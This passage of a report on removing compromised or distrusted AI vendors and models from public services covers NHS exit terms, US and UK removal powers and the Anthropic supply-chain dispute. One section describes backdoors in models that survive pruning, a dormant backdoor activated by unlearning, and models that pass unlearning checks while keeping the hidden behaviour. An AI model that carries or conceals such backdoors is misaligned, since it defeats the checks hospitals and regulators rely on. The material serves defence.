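The prime minister called the attack "AI-enabled" (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The term refers to the attackers' tools and does not mean that any AI the department uses was compromised. The government had not published the cause, and the department said it had found no evidence of customer data loss.

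The department had prepared for a shutdown, and said in a December written answer published by UK Parliament that it had followed "well-rehearsed plans". Self-employed claimants have to report their earnings every month, and their payments depend on these reports. While they could not report online, the department asked them to come to a jobcentre, or a case manager phoned them. This worked because the department still had offices and staff who knew the procedure, and could keep paying people without the website.

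The shutdown caused some disruption. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* covers missing payments, backdating new claims, avoiding sanctions and watching for scams. These problems would mainly affect people making a new claim or reporting a change, and a statement about regular payments does not cover them. No one has published a cost for the shutdown yet.

The department chose to disconnect, while Synnovis had little choice after the ransomware attack. This probably explains some of the difference in recovery time, as does the fact that one was a website and the other a laboratory. A buyer that isolates a suspect system early can often keep a clean part of the service running, which is much harder after an attacker has disabled everything.

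### How likely a compromise has to be

Suppose that leaving a compromised system on costs £2 million a day, and working without it costs £50,000 a day. Both figures are invented. If p is the chance that the system is compromised, leaving it on costs £2 million × p a day on average. Isolating it costs £50,000 whether or not it was compromised. Isolation is cheaper when:

p > £50,000 ÷ £2,000,000 = 0.025, or 2.5%

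So the hospital should isolate the system even if it is probably fine. If the chance of compromise is exactly 2.5%, 39 of every 40 shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and together the 40 would cost as much as one day of a real compromise. Managers need to explain this to staff in advance. Otherwise, staff will start looking for ways around the shutdown after several false alarms.

The threshold also means that weak evidence can justify isolating a model. In the earlier scanner example, a flagged model had only about an 8% chance of being bad. That was too low to justify cancelling a contract, but it is more than three times the threshold for isolating the model while somebody investigates.

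Suppose partial isolation costs £10,000 a day and prevents 80% of the damage. Its average cost is £10,000 plus £400,000 × p. With these figures, leaving the system on is cheapest below about 0.6%, partial isolation is cheapest between about 0.6% and 10%, and a full shutdown is cheapest above 10%. The flagged model would be partially isolated, provided that the measures suit the suspected attack. Read-only use, for example, would not prevent 80% of the damage from a data theft.

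The simple formula assumes that isolation stops all further damage. If the vendor already holds half the data at risk, isolation might prevent only half the loss, and the threshold doubles to 5%. The formula also assumes that every day is the same. Thieves tend to take the most valuable data early, so the first hours of isolation prevent more loss than the tenth day, while the disruption from working without the tool often worsens as the backlog grows. A hospital could therefore reasonably isolate at once on weak evidence, then require stronger evidence each day to stay offline.

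The most serious omission is harm to patients from losing the tool. If the hospital valued that harm at £150,000 a day, working without the tool would cost £200,000 a day and the threshold would rise to 10%. The Synnovis case shows that this harm can be large. The company's estimated loss alone averages about £180,000 a day over six months, although this probably includes the cost of rebuilding its systems as well as of working without them. But a compromised tool can hurt patients too, so the £2 million has to include the wrong doses and missed allergies it might cause, or the decision will be biased.

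It is better for clinicians to decide in advance when each tool should be disconnected, because weighing the risk of a death is difficult and nobody should be attempting it for the first time during an emergency. They could switch off an AI scribe on modest suspicion, because a doctor can write the notes. Disconnecting a tool that picks out likely strokes on brain scans is riskier, since an hour's delay can leave a patient disabled. The hospital would want a radiologist reading every scan before it disconnected that tool, unless the tool was giving dangerous results.

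## Removing the component, undoing its effects and restoring service

Isolation stops the damage from growing, but it leaves the compromised component in place and does not undo its changes. The hospital or its vendor still has to remove the component, check the work it did, and find a replacement that clinicians can trust. Software is usually easier to replace than a model, because a clean copy of the same program normally exists.

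### Removing a software package

Uninstalling the package is rarely enough, as the background service left by the LiteLLM malware showed. On the buyer's own machines, removal should go roughly like this:

1. Choose a known good version. It should date from before the attackers got in, and its hash should match a record that somebody saved before then.
2. Rebuild the machine from scratch. An attacker who could run code could have changed any file, so a repair may miss something. If staff cannot rebuild a machine, perhaps because it controls a scanner, they have to search it for startup files, background services, scheduled tasks and user accounts that the malware added.
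3. Delete stored copies of the bad version. Download caches, ready-made images and backups can all reinstall it weeks later.
4. Issue new credentials to the rebuilt machine only. Malware that is still running on an old machine would read the new ones too. Somebody should then try each old key and confirm that it no longer works. This check would have caught the key that LiteLLM listed for cancellation in May and never cancelled.
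5. Find out what anyone did with the stolen credentials. If the logs show an unfamiliar login to another system, that system needs the same treatment.
6. Restore the data and reconnect the links one at a time, watching the outbound traffic. Staff should take data from the backups but not programs, since a backup made after the break-in may contain the malware.

When a hospital buys a service, the vendor does most of this work. The hospital can ask when the vendor rebuilt its machines, from which version, and which credentials it rotated. Whatever the vendor answers, the hospital should replace its own credentials for the service.

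### Removing a model and everything made from it

Deleting a model's weights takes seconds, but finding everything people have made from the model takes much longer. Some of those things can carry the problem into the replacement.

| Made from the model | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions | They started from the tampered weights, so a backdoor may have survived | Withdraw them and repeat the fine-tuning on a clean model |
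| Compressed copies | They hold nearly the same weights under a different hash | Withdraw them and compress a clean model |
| Data the model labelled | A new model trained on wrong labels will learn the same mistakes | Relabel the data or leave it out |
| Models trained on its outputs | They may have copied its behaviour | Retrain them without those outputs |
| Stored outputs, such as notes and risk scores | Clinicians may still be relying on them | Mark them, review them and correct them |

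The labels a component produced are probably the easiest of its effects to overlook. If a triage model marks scans as normal and the hospital later trains a better model on those labels, any mistakes in them will still affect the new model after the old one is removed. The hospital needs a record of which version produced each label, or it may have to discard the whole set.

Staff should keep stored outputs in patients' records and add a visible correction rather than deleting them, because a later doctor may need to know why a colleague made a decision. Investigators will want one copy of the tampered weights, stored offline where nobody can load it by accident.

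A hospital that uses a hosted model has no weights to delete, so it should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that they have withdrawn the compromised version everywhere, including where it served as a backup.

### Cleaning a backdoored model instead of replacing it

Replacing a model can be expensive, particularly if a hospital has adapted it to its own patients, so researchers have tried to remove the backdoor and keep the rest of the model. The three main methods are fine-tuning on clean data, pruning and unlearning.

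Fine-tuning on clean examples is meant to make the model gradually lose the hidden behaviour. The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested weakened slowly under this training. But a tester who does not already know the trigger cannot tell from the training when the backdoor has gone.

Pruning removes some of a model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations. Defenders usually start with neurons that do little on ordinary inputs, because a backdoor may be using them. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) tested pruning on image models. The backdoor kept working across a wide range of pruning levels and weakened clearly only after pruning had removed many neurons and made the model much worse at its normal job. If a hospital pruned a scan-reading model this heavily, it might remove the backdoor but cause the model to miss tumours.

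Unlearning is extra training that pushes a model away from a particular response. It normally requires knowing what to remove, but two recent studies of language models suggest that defenders may not need to know this. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others. A defender could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and train the model to forget it, which might also suppress the attacker's backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) reports much the same effect, which makes it more believable.

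Unlearning in *BackFlush* was quick, with the training error falling from about 2 to about 0 within 100 batches of examples. This error measures how well the model learned the new task, not whether an attacker's backdoor is gone. One variant kept the model useful, while another removed the backdoor but made the model worse. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* concedes that an attacker could design a backdoor so different from the planted ones that removing them would not affect it.

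Unlearning can even do harm. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* describes a dormant backdoor that activates when someone applies unlearning to the model. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes models that pass the standard unlearning checks but still produce the supposedly forgotten material when a trigger is present.

A clean-up is therefore hard to verify. Suppose it removes the backdoor from 800 of 1,000 tampered models, and a later test catches 90% of the 200 failures. The other 20 pass along with the 800 clean models, so about 2.4% of the models that pass still have a backdoor. If the test catches only half of the failures, which is optimistic when the trigger is unknown, the figure is about 11%. These numbers are invented, but both results are far above the 1 in 1,000 used earlier for a model that nobody had reason to suspect.

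Replacing a compromised model is better than repairing it whenever a clean version exists. If investigators know which training records were poisoned, the developer can delete them and retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them. This is often affordable for a small hospital model or a fine-tuned one. A company that has spent heavily on training a large model will be more tempted to repair it, so buyers should ask whether the company retrained the model or repaired it.

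### A look-back review of 3,600 scans

Removing a model does not help the patients it has already assessed incorrectly. A look-back review finds them by rechecking the model's past outputs, and its cost depends heavily on how precisely the hospital can determine when patients were exposed.

For example, a hospital might learn that its triage model, which sorts 400 scans a day by urgency, was compromised at some point in the past 30 days. Rechecking all 12,000 scans from that period, at five minutes each, would take 1,000 clinician hours. If the version logs show that the tampered version ran for only nine of those days, the hospital would have to recheck 3,600 scans, which would take 300 hours. That would save 700 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of one radiologist's full-time work.

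The hospital should allow some margin if the start or end time is uncertain. Adding a day on either side brings the total to 4,400 scans and about 367 hours. The extra 67 hours are worth spending to avoid missing the first day of an attack.

Patients whose scans the model marked as not urgent should come first, because some of them may still be waiting. Radiologists may already have read many of the scans as part of their normal work. Those scans need less attention, unless the radiologist saw the model's answer first and may have trusted it.

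Reviewers should not see the original answer either. Mixing in some scans from before the compromise, without telling reviewers which they are, also helps because every model makes mistakes and these scans show its usual error rate. If the error rate is the same in both groups, the tampering may have had little effect on the answers.

Checking a random sample is a poor substitute for the full review, although it would be cheaper. If a sample of 300 scans contains no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the scans are wrong, but that could still mean errors for up to 36 of the 3,600 patients. If a backdoor affects only a rare kind of scan, the sample could easily include none of that kind. The hospital could first run a clean model over all 3,600 scans and have radiologists start with those where the two models disagree, but they should still read the rest.

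### Whom to tell and when to recall a patient

The clinicians who used the tool need to know immediately, since they may be about to act on one of its answers. The vendor needs to know so that it can warn other customers. In England, the hospital should also tell NHS England's cyber security centre. It should tell the medical device regulator, the MHRA, as well, because a model that triages scans is a medical device. If someone has stolen or altered personal data in a way that puts people at risk, the hospital has 72 hours from discovering it to notify the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

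A software error in GP surgeries is a useful precedent for dealing with affected patients. In 2016 the MHRA investigated a fault in SystmOne, a record system from TPP. Its version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, had given some patients the wrong score. Doctors use the score to decide whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The MHRA considered the risk to patients low, and GPs were to contact patients who needed further action.

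This is a sensible rule for a compromised model too. A risk score that changes from 4% to 5% makes no difference to treatment, but one that changes from 8% to 14% may mean the patient should have been offered a drug. With scans, the hospital should recall a patient when the corrected reading would change the diagnosis, the treatment or the urgency of the next appointment. It should telephone anyone with a serious missed finding the same day, without waiting for the review to finish. Healthcare providers in England also have a legal duty to be open with patients when a safety incident causes significant harm, even if nothing can be done about it.

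Public announcements are harder to time. In May 2018 the health secretary told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women in England had missed an invitation to their final breast screening, and at first blamed a computer fault. About a month later the government cut the estimate to 174,000. The announcement had frightened many women who had not missed a scan, but waiting would have delayed help for those who had. A hospital with good version logs has less of this problem because it can write to the affected patients from the start.

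### Testing the replacement and readmitting the vendor

A standby model is useful only if it does not share the fault, so the hospital should check that the standby's AI bill of materials does not list the compromised model's parent. The hospital should also test the standby in advance, because there will be little time during an emergency.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. After a compromise, staff can return to an earlier version on the register if it predates the tampering. Any other version needs testing before clinicians use it.

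The hospital could first test the replacement triage model on stored scans with known correct readings, including some from each type of scanner it uses. It could then run the model alongside the radiologists for a week without showing them its answers. At 400 scans a day, this would give 2,800 comparisons and show whether the model works on local patients, but it would be weak evidence that the model has no rarely triggered backdoor. The hospital also has to update its safety records, because the new model can make different mistakes from the old one.

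Before ending the old service, the hospital should export its data, including the logs and the version that produced each result. It should then load the export into another system to check that other software can read it. Results from the exposed days need a label so that staff using the new system do not mistake them for reliable records.

The old vendor may want to come back. A hospital could reasonably ask it for:

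- a written account of how the attackers got in and when
- evidence that it has rebuilt the affected systems and rotated their credentials
- a new version with a fixed name, which the hospital can test as if it were a new product
- an independent check of the fix
- a trial period with access to fewer records and a right to disconnect at once

The trial period matters because a vendor can fix one weakness and still have others, as LiteLLM's second compromise showed. Permanently banning a vendor also has drawbacks, because its competitors may be no safer and vendors might become slower to admit a breach.

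### Exit terms in the NHS Federated Data Platform contract

The best-documented dispute over leaving a large NHS data supplier concerns the Federated Data Platform (FDP), which connects data held in different NHS systems and helps hospitals with tasks such as scheduling operations. In November 2023, a group of companies led by the US firm Palantir won the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years. Nobody has shown that the platform is compromised, and critics mostly object to Palantir itself and to the NHS depending on it. But a buyer removing a compromised platform would face many of the same exit problems.

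In a House of Commons debate in April 2026, the MP Martin Wrigley said the contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform "delivers no software—not one line". He called it a subscription that would leave the NHS with no software or intellectual property when it ended (Westminster Brief, *NHS Federated Data Platform*, 2026).

The contract supports his account of the platform itself. The software schedule in Contracts Finder's *FDP Services Agreement* has "None" under both supplier software and third-party software. The only product it lists is a cloud subscription to Palantir's Foundry for the term of the contract. The NHS therefore has no copy of Foundry that it could keep running.

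Wrigley also said that Palantir owns any programming written under the contract. NHS England's *Contract explainer* contradicts this. It says that Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, but that NHS England owns the material it commissions, including a common set of data definitions and the products that the NHS builds. If so, the NHS would keep this material after leaving Foundry, but programs written for Foundry may need a lot of rewriting before they run anywhere else.

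How much code needs rewriting depends on the product. The privacy campaigners medconfidential argue in *The debate around last week's Palantir Debate in Westminster Hall* that an AI could adapt some of the code in seconds and that the result could be checked within hours. They are more worried about Cancer360 and OPTICA, two of the platform's main products, which they describe as Palantir monopolies. A replacement supplier would probably have to build its own versions.

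The government bases its defence on control of the contract and the data. In a written answer of 5 June, published by UK Parliament (2026), the health department said that NHS England can suspend or terminate the services for a breach, or terminate them "for convenience", meaning without proving fault. It added that NHS organisations keep control of their data after termination. NHS England says these organisations can export data at any time, and that the contract has terms for moving data and services to another supplier or back to the NHS.

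These protections are valuable, but a right to leave does not by itself provide a practical way to do so. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 16th March 2026* (2026) records that Lord Kamall asked in the House of Lords what specific measures would let the NHS move smoothly to another supplier. The minister's reply, in Westminster Brief's *NHS* (2026), was mostly about data control and security, and she named no specific measure for the move.

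NHS England says patient record systems remain the primary clinical record, so hospitals could keep treating patients without the platform. They would lose tools for planning operations and discharges. The loss would be worse at hospitals that no longer have an alternative, and Wrigley told MPs that NHS England's planning rules require hospitals to remove their existing local data analysis systems. If so, the rules remove the fallback hospitals would need in an emergency.

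The initial term ends in March 2027, and under NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) the contract expires then unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants an extension. Expiry is a good default for a buyer, because forgetting to act does not commit it to more years. But in November 2026 the government chose to extend the contract by two years. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reported that the search for a new contract would start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months.

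That timetable is tight. According to *Palantir* (2026), a statement from the Doctors' Association UK, the current contract will end in March 2029. A search that began in July 2027 would finish around January 2029, leaving about three months to move 168 hospital trusts if all those signed up by June were using the platform. A search that began after September 2027 would finish after the contract ended. The association backs a call to write the exit plan now instead of waiting for a new supplier. That seems right because much of the work does not depend on which supplier wins.

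Support after a contract ends may give a buyer more time to replace the supplier. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. He therefore rejects the reported argument that the government had to extend the contract because it could not replace Palantir within four months. If the contract had expired in March 2027, the full 24 months of support would have lasted until March 2029, when the extended contract ends. But the extension may give the NHS more time overall if the support is still available afterwards.

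Leaving a supplier can also be expensive. In 2023, before Palantir won the FDP contract, NHS England gave it a separate 12-month contract, worth £24.9 million, to move products from its pandemic-era platform to whichever supplier was chosen.

Support from the outgoing vendor works well when the buyer is only switching vendors, but after a compromise it could mean running a suspect platform for two more years. NHS England says it has "step-in rights", which let it take control of the service and limit access to data in an extreme event. It could use these rights to shut people out, but it probably could not run Foundry for long without Palantir's help.

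The contract also gives NHS England little warning of changes that might need retesting. It requires three months' notice of most new software but exempts cloud updates, and Foundry is cloud software.

The government's newer template for large service contracts, Find Tender's *Schedule 21 (Exit Management)* (2025), separately defines an "Emergency Exit", which includes most terminations with less than six months' notice. Removing a compromised service would almost always qualify. A buyer should therefore have an exit plan that works without the vendor's cooperation. It should rehearse the plan by loading a recent export into another system and timing how long it takes to produce the first usable theatre list.

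## Government orders to exclude or remove an AI vendor

NHS England can choose when to leave Palantir, but governments sometimes make that choice for public bodies through a removal order, which tells them to stop using a named vendor or product. The best-documented order against an AI model began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump told every US federal agency to stop using Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. The order arose from a dispute over what the military could use Claude for. Nobody had shown that Claude had been tampered with, so it was distrusted rather than compromised.

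### Powers in the US, the UK and Australia

Under the US Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a council of officials from several agencies can recommend an order to exclude or remove a vendor or product. The homeland security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the defense secretary for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The vendor normally gets notice and 30 days to respond. A standard contract clause requires federal contractors to check a government website for new orders, report any affected product and pass the same duties to their subcontractors.

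The same Act created a faster route, section 4713, for the head of a single agency. The agency head must conclude in writing that the step is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The vendor again gets 30 days to respond, but in an urgent case the agency head can act first and hear the vendor afterwards. The Defense Department also has an older power, section 3252, which covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons. It also requires the department to consider less intrusive measures, but gives the vendor no set period to respond.

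In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 lets a buyer reject a bidder that poses a threat to national security. A buyer that is not a government department, such as a hospital trust, needs a minister's agreement first. A minister can also investigate a supplier, hear its side and put it on a published debarment list. The entry can describe contracts from which every buyer must exclude the supplier. The supplier has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the listing.

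These UK powers mainly control new contracts. For existing ones, the Act lets the buyer terminate if the supplier becomes excludable after winning the contract, but the buyer must first explain its reasons and listen to the supplier. If the problem is a subcontractor, the supplier gets a chance to replace it. That would suit a service like the Leicester scribe, where the hospitals might want to keep Accurx but remove one of its subcontractors. The right to terminate does not cover contracts awarded under the rules in force before February 2025, such as Palantir's.

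In the UK Government's procurement note PPN 025, *Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement* (June 2026), ministers tell central departments and their agencies to identify AI purchases that matter to national security and discuss them early with the science and technology department. Buyers should also use the Procurement Act's national security exemption where they can justify it. The exemption frees a purchase from the Act's usual rules, so a department can choose a trusted supplier from the start, but it does not help to remove a supplier already in place. Hospital trusts and councils are outside the note's scope, although the government invites them to consider the guidance.

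In February 2025 the head of Australia's Home Affairs department issued two directions under the government's protective security rules. The first told federal departments to remove the products, applications and web services of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from all their systems and devices, and to block new installations. The second did the same for Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and set a deadline of 1 April, less than six weeks later. Agencies could seek exemptions for work such as law enforcement. Kaspersky objected that it had received no warning and that no technical assessment supported the decision. The directions do not bind the states, which run Australia's public hospitals.

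| Power | Who decides | Ground | Is the vendor heard? | Deadline for buyers | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on the council's recommendation | Homeland security, defense or intelligence chief | Supply chain risk | Yes, over 30 days | Set in the order | Bound through a contract clause |
| US section 4713 | Head of one agency | Supply chain risk | Yes, but afterwards if urgent | Set by the agency | Bound in work for that agency |
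| US section 3252 | Defense secretary | Risk from an "adversary" | No set procedure | Set by the department | Bound on national security systems |
| UK exclusion | The buyer, usually with a minister's agreement | Threat to national security | Yes | None; applies to one purchase | Buyers can object to a subcontractor |
| UK debarment | A minister | Threat to national security, among others | Yes, with a right of appeal | Applies to new contracts | Listed subcontractors count too |
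| Australian direction | Head of Home Affairs | Unacceptable security risk | No formal hearing | Set in the direction | Not directly |

### The dispute over Claude

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later appeal ruling, describes how the relationship failed. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions in its contracts, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

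The government's main concern was who would control the model. Judge Gregory Katsas later wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear has a technical basis, because a developer can change a model's behaviour and customers may not notice until the model refuses a task, which for a military user could happen during an operation. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were justification enough (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

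Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company without ties to foreign adversaries was neither. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the government's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The company had also stated its restrictions openly in the contract, so the department knew about them before relying on the product.

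Both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree about the remedy. The department was free to stop buying Claude. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, noted that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. Ending its own contracts would not have removed Claude from products that other companies supplied to it. A supply chain order can do that, which gives the department a practical reason to prefer one.

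### Six months to leave, or one weekend

In a social media post on Friday 27 February, Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but gave those already using it six months to phase it out. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that one of the first responses came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies. GSA removed Anthropic from its main catalogue of approved suppliers and from USAi.gov, a site where agencies test AI tools. This made new purchases harder but did not switch off any existing service.

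The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) disabled Claude within days instead of using the six months. It had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025, after Anthropic offered the service to government for $1. On the evening of the order, its deputy chief AI officer emailed staff that the department would disable Claude and preserve their user history. On the following Monday, staff could no longer log in, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. An employee at HHS's Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

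Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reported that staff were to transfer their work to other approved AI tools. The department could act quickly because people reached Claude, a hosted model, through a central login, and because it already had alternatives. But after an account is closed, staff still have to rebuild the prompts, tested workflows and connected programs they made around it. There was no evidence of tampering, so there was no security reason to cut everyone off before they had moved that work. Preserving the user history gave them at least some material to transfer.

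The Defense Department set its own deadline of 2 September. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the department, lost its access in June.

Contractors had a harder job working out what the government wanted from them. On 27 February Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A defence supplier that took this literally would have had to stop using Claude even to draft its own marketing. In court, the government described a much narrower ban. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists its statements about the section 3252 order:

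- Contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies.
- The order did not reach projects on which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.
- A contractor with an ordinary licence could even use Claude to write software for a military national security system, unless the department separately told it not to.

Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* records a similar concession, that the department would not dismiss contractors for using Claude outside defence work. A buyer or supplier should therefore read the formal order before acting on an announcement, although this may mean waiting for it. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice of the section 4713 decision on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

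### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on both section 3252 and section 4713. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 order and the president's directive in a federal court in California, but only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under section 4713.

The California court acted first, on 26 March, when Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders while the case continued. In her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she found that the government had likely violated the company's rights by giving it no notice or chance to respond. She also found that the department had skipped safeguards required by Congress, such as considering less intrusive measures. In the accompanying order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) restored the earlier position but left the government free to take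 other lawful action, so an agency could still stop using Claude for its own reasons.

The injunction took effect on 2 April. Four days later, the government reported that it had withdrawn its guidance against Anthropic and restored access, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic blacklisting blocked for now*. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that federal workers were by then learning they could log back in. For staff who had lost access on 2 March, the ban had lasted about five weeks.

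On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the section 4713 order. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Claude was therefore available again in civilian agencies but still excluded from the Defense Department.

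The final rulings left the same split. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. The government had by then supplied the evidence behind its actions, which she called "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She concluded that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, and she barred it from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Days later, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, wrote that the department still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

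On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 order by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains how much the ruling depended on the definition of supply chain risk. The law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something, with no need for bad intent, so what Anthropic might do to Claude matters regardless of its reasons.

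Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable is a risk. That reading is a serious problem for AI vendors, because nearly all of them restrict what customers may do with their models. The majority would probably answer that few such restrictions concern functions the military considers necessary.

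The two courts applied different laws, which helps explain their opposite results. Section 3252 refers to the risk that an "adversary" may subvert a system, while section 4713 refers to "any person". The California court also decided constitutional claims about speech and fair process, and the D.C. Circuit gave the department "more deference" on national security.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Civilian agencies | Defense Department |
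|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 6 March | Removal orders | Stop, with six months to phase out | Remove within 180 days |
| 26 March | California court suspends the orders | May use Claude again from 2 April | Section 4713 order still applies |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 order | No change | Removal continues |
| 27 August | California court rules for Anthropic | Government may not enforce the ban | Section 3252 order unlawful; section 4713 order still applies |
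| 25 September | D.C. Circuit rules for the department | No change | Exclusion upheld |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, reports that the court had not decided by 20 November and expects it to agree, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, but a defence contractor planning to replace Claude should allow for the possibility that the order may be overturned.

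### Civilian agencies buy Claude again

The health department (HHS), which earlier disabled Claude over a weekend, now plans to buy it without competition. In a notice on 19 October, HHS said that only Claude could meet its needs while it prepared a wider competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) lists those needs, which include chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Several companies sell tools for all of these, and in March HHS had told its staff to use those tools.

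The notice is less contradictory if the need is to keep existing work running, as HHS described it, because only Claude can continue a Claude deployment. But almost any incumbent supplier could make the same argument. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence and that avoiding the trouble of switching was "not a normal justification". Her criticism seems fair, especially since the department had already been through one sudden removal and had seven months to prepare for another.

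As of December 2026, civilian agencies can buy Claude through a federal discount scheme, while the Defense Department treats the same models as a supply chain risk. Anthropic extended its $1 offer, which was due to end in September, by a month (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026). On 27 October, GSA announced a replacement deal with a 40% discount, no minimum purchase and charges based on use (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). An agency that uses Claude and also works with the Defense Department needs to keep its defence work separate.

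Buyers can also lose access to a hosted model without any removal order. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of cyber security concerns. According to Newsday, Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for all users, including Americans. The government lifted the restriction some weeks later. A British hospital relying on one of those models would have lost it, though it was not the target of the order and had no say in it, and would have needed the same fallback as if the model had been compromised.

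### Chinese models that anyone can download

Removing an open-weight model is harder, because each organisation can hold its own copies. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Its examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

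Removing an AI vendor could plausibly take years across a whole economy, but many single services could probably do it faster. If a program sends its requests to a model through a gateway, engineers can redirect them in a day, and most of the remaining work is testing the replacement. Removal is slower when a product is built on a renamed, fine-tuned copy of a Chinese model, because the buyer first has to discover that the model is there. The UK government would struggle to do this because it has no central record of the models its departments use.

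The companies in the report chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They also have security advantages over hosted models. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send patients' data to the developer. It can record the model's hash and keep the same version for years, and neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off remotely. American technology companies have also defended open models for federal use. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to a draft GSA contract clause that might exclude open-source AI. Some of them have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

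The security argument against Chinese models is that their government could press a developer to train in a backdoor, which current tests could easily miss. Tests could also miss a backdoor in an American model, but a buyer may reasonably think that some developers are more likely than others to face such pressure. The risk depends a lot on how the model is used: a compromised model that writes code for a benefits system could do a great deal of harm, while one that summarises public documents on an isolated machine can do little.

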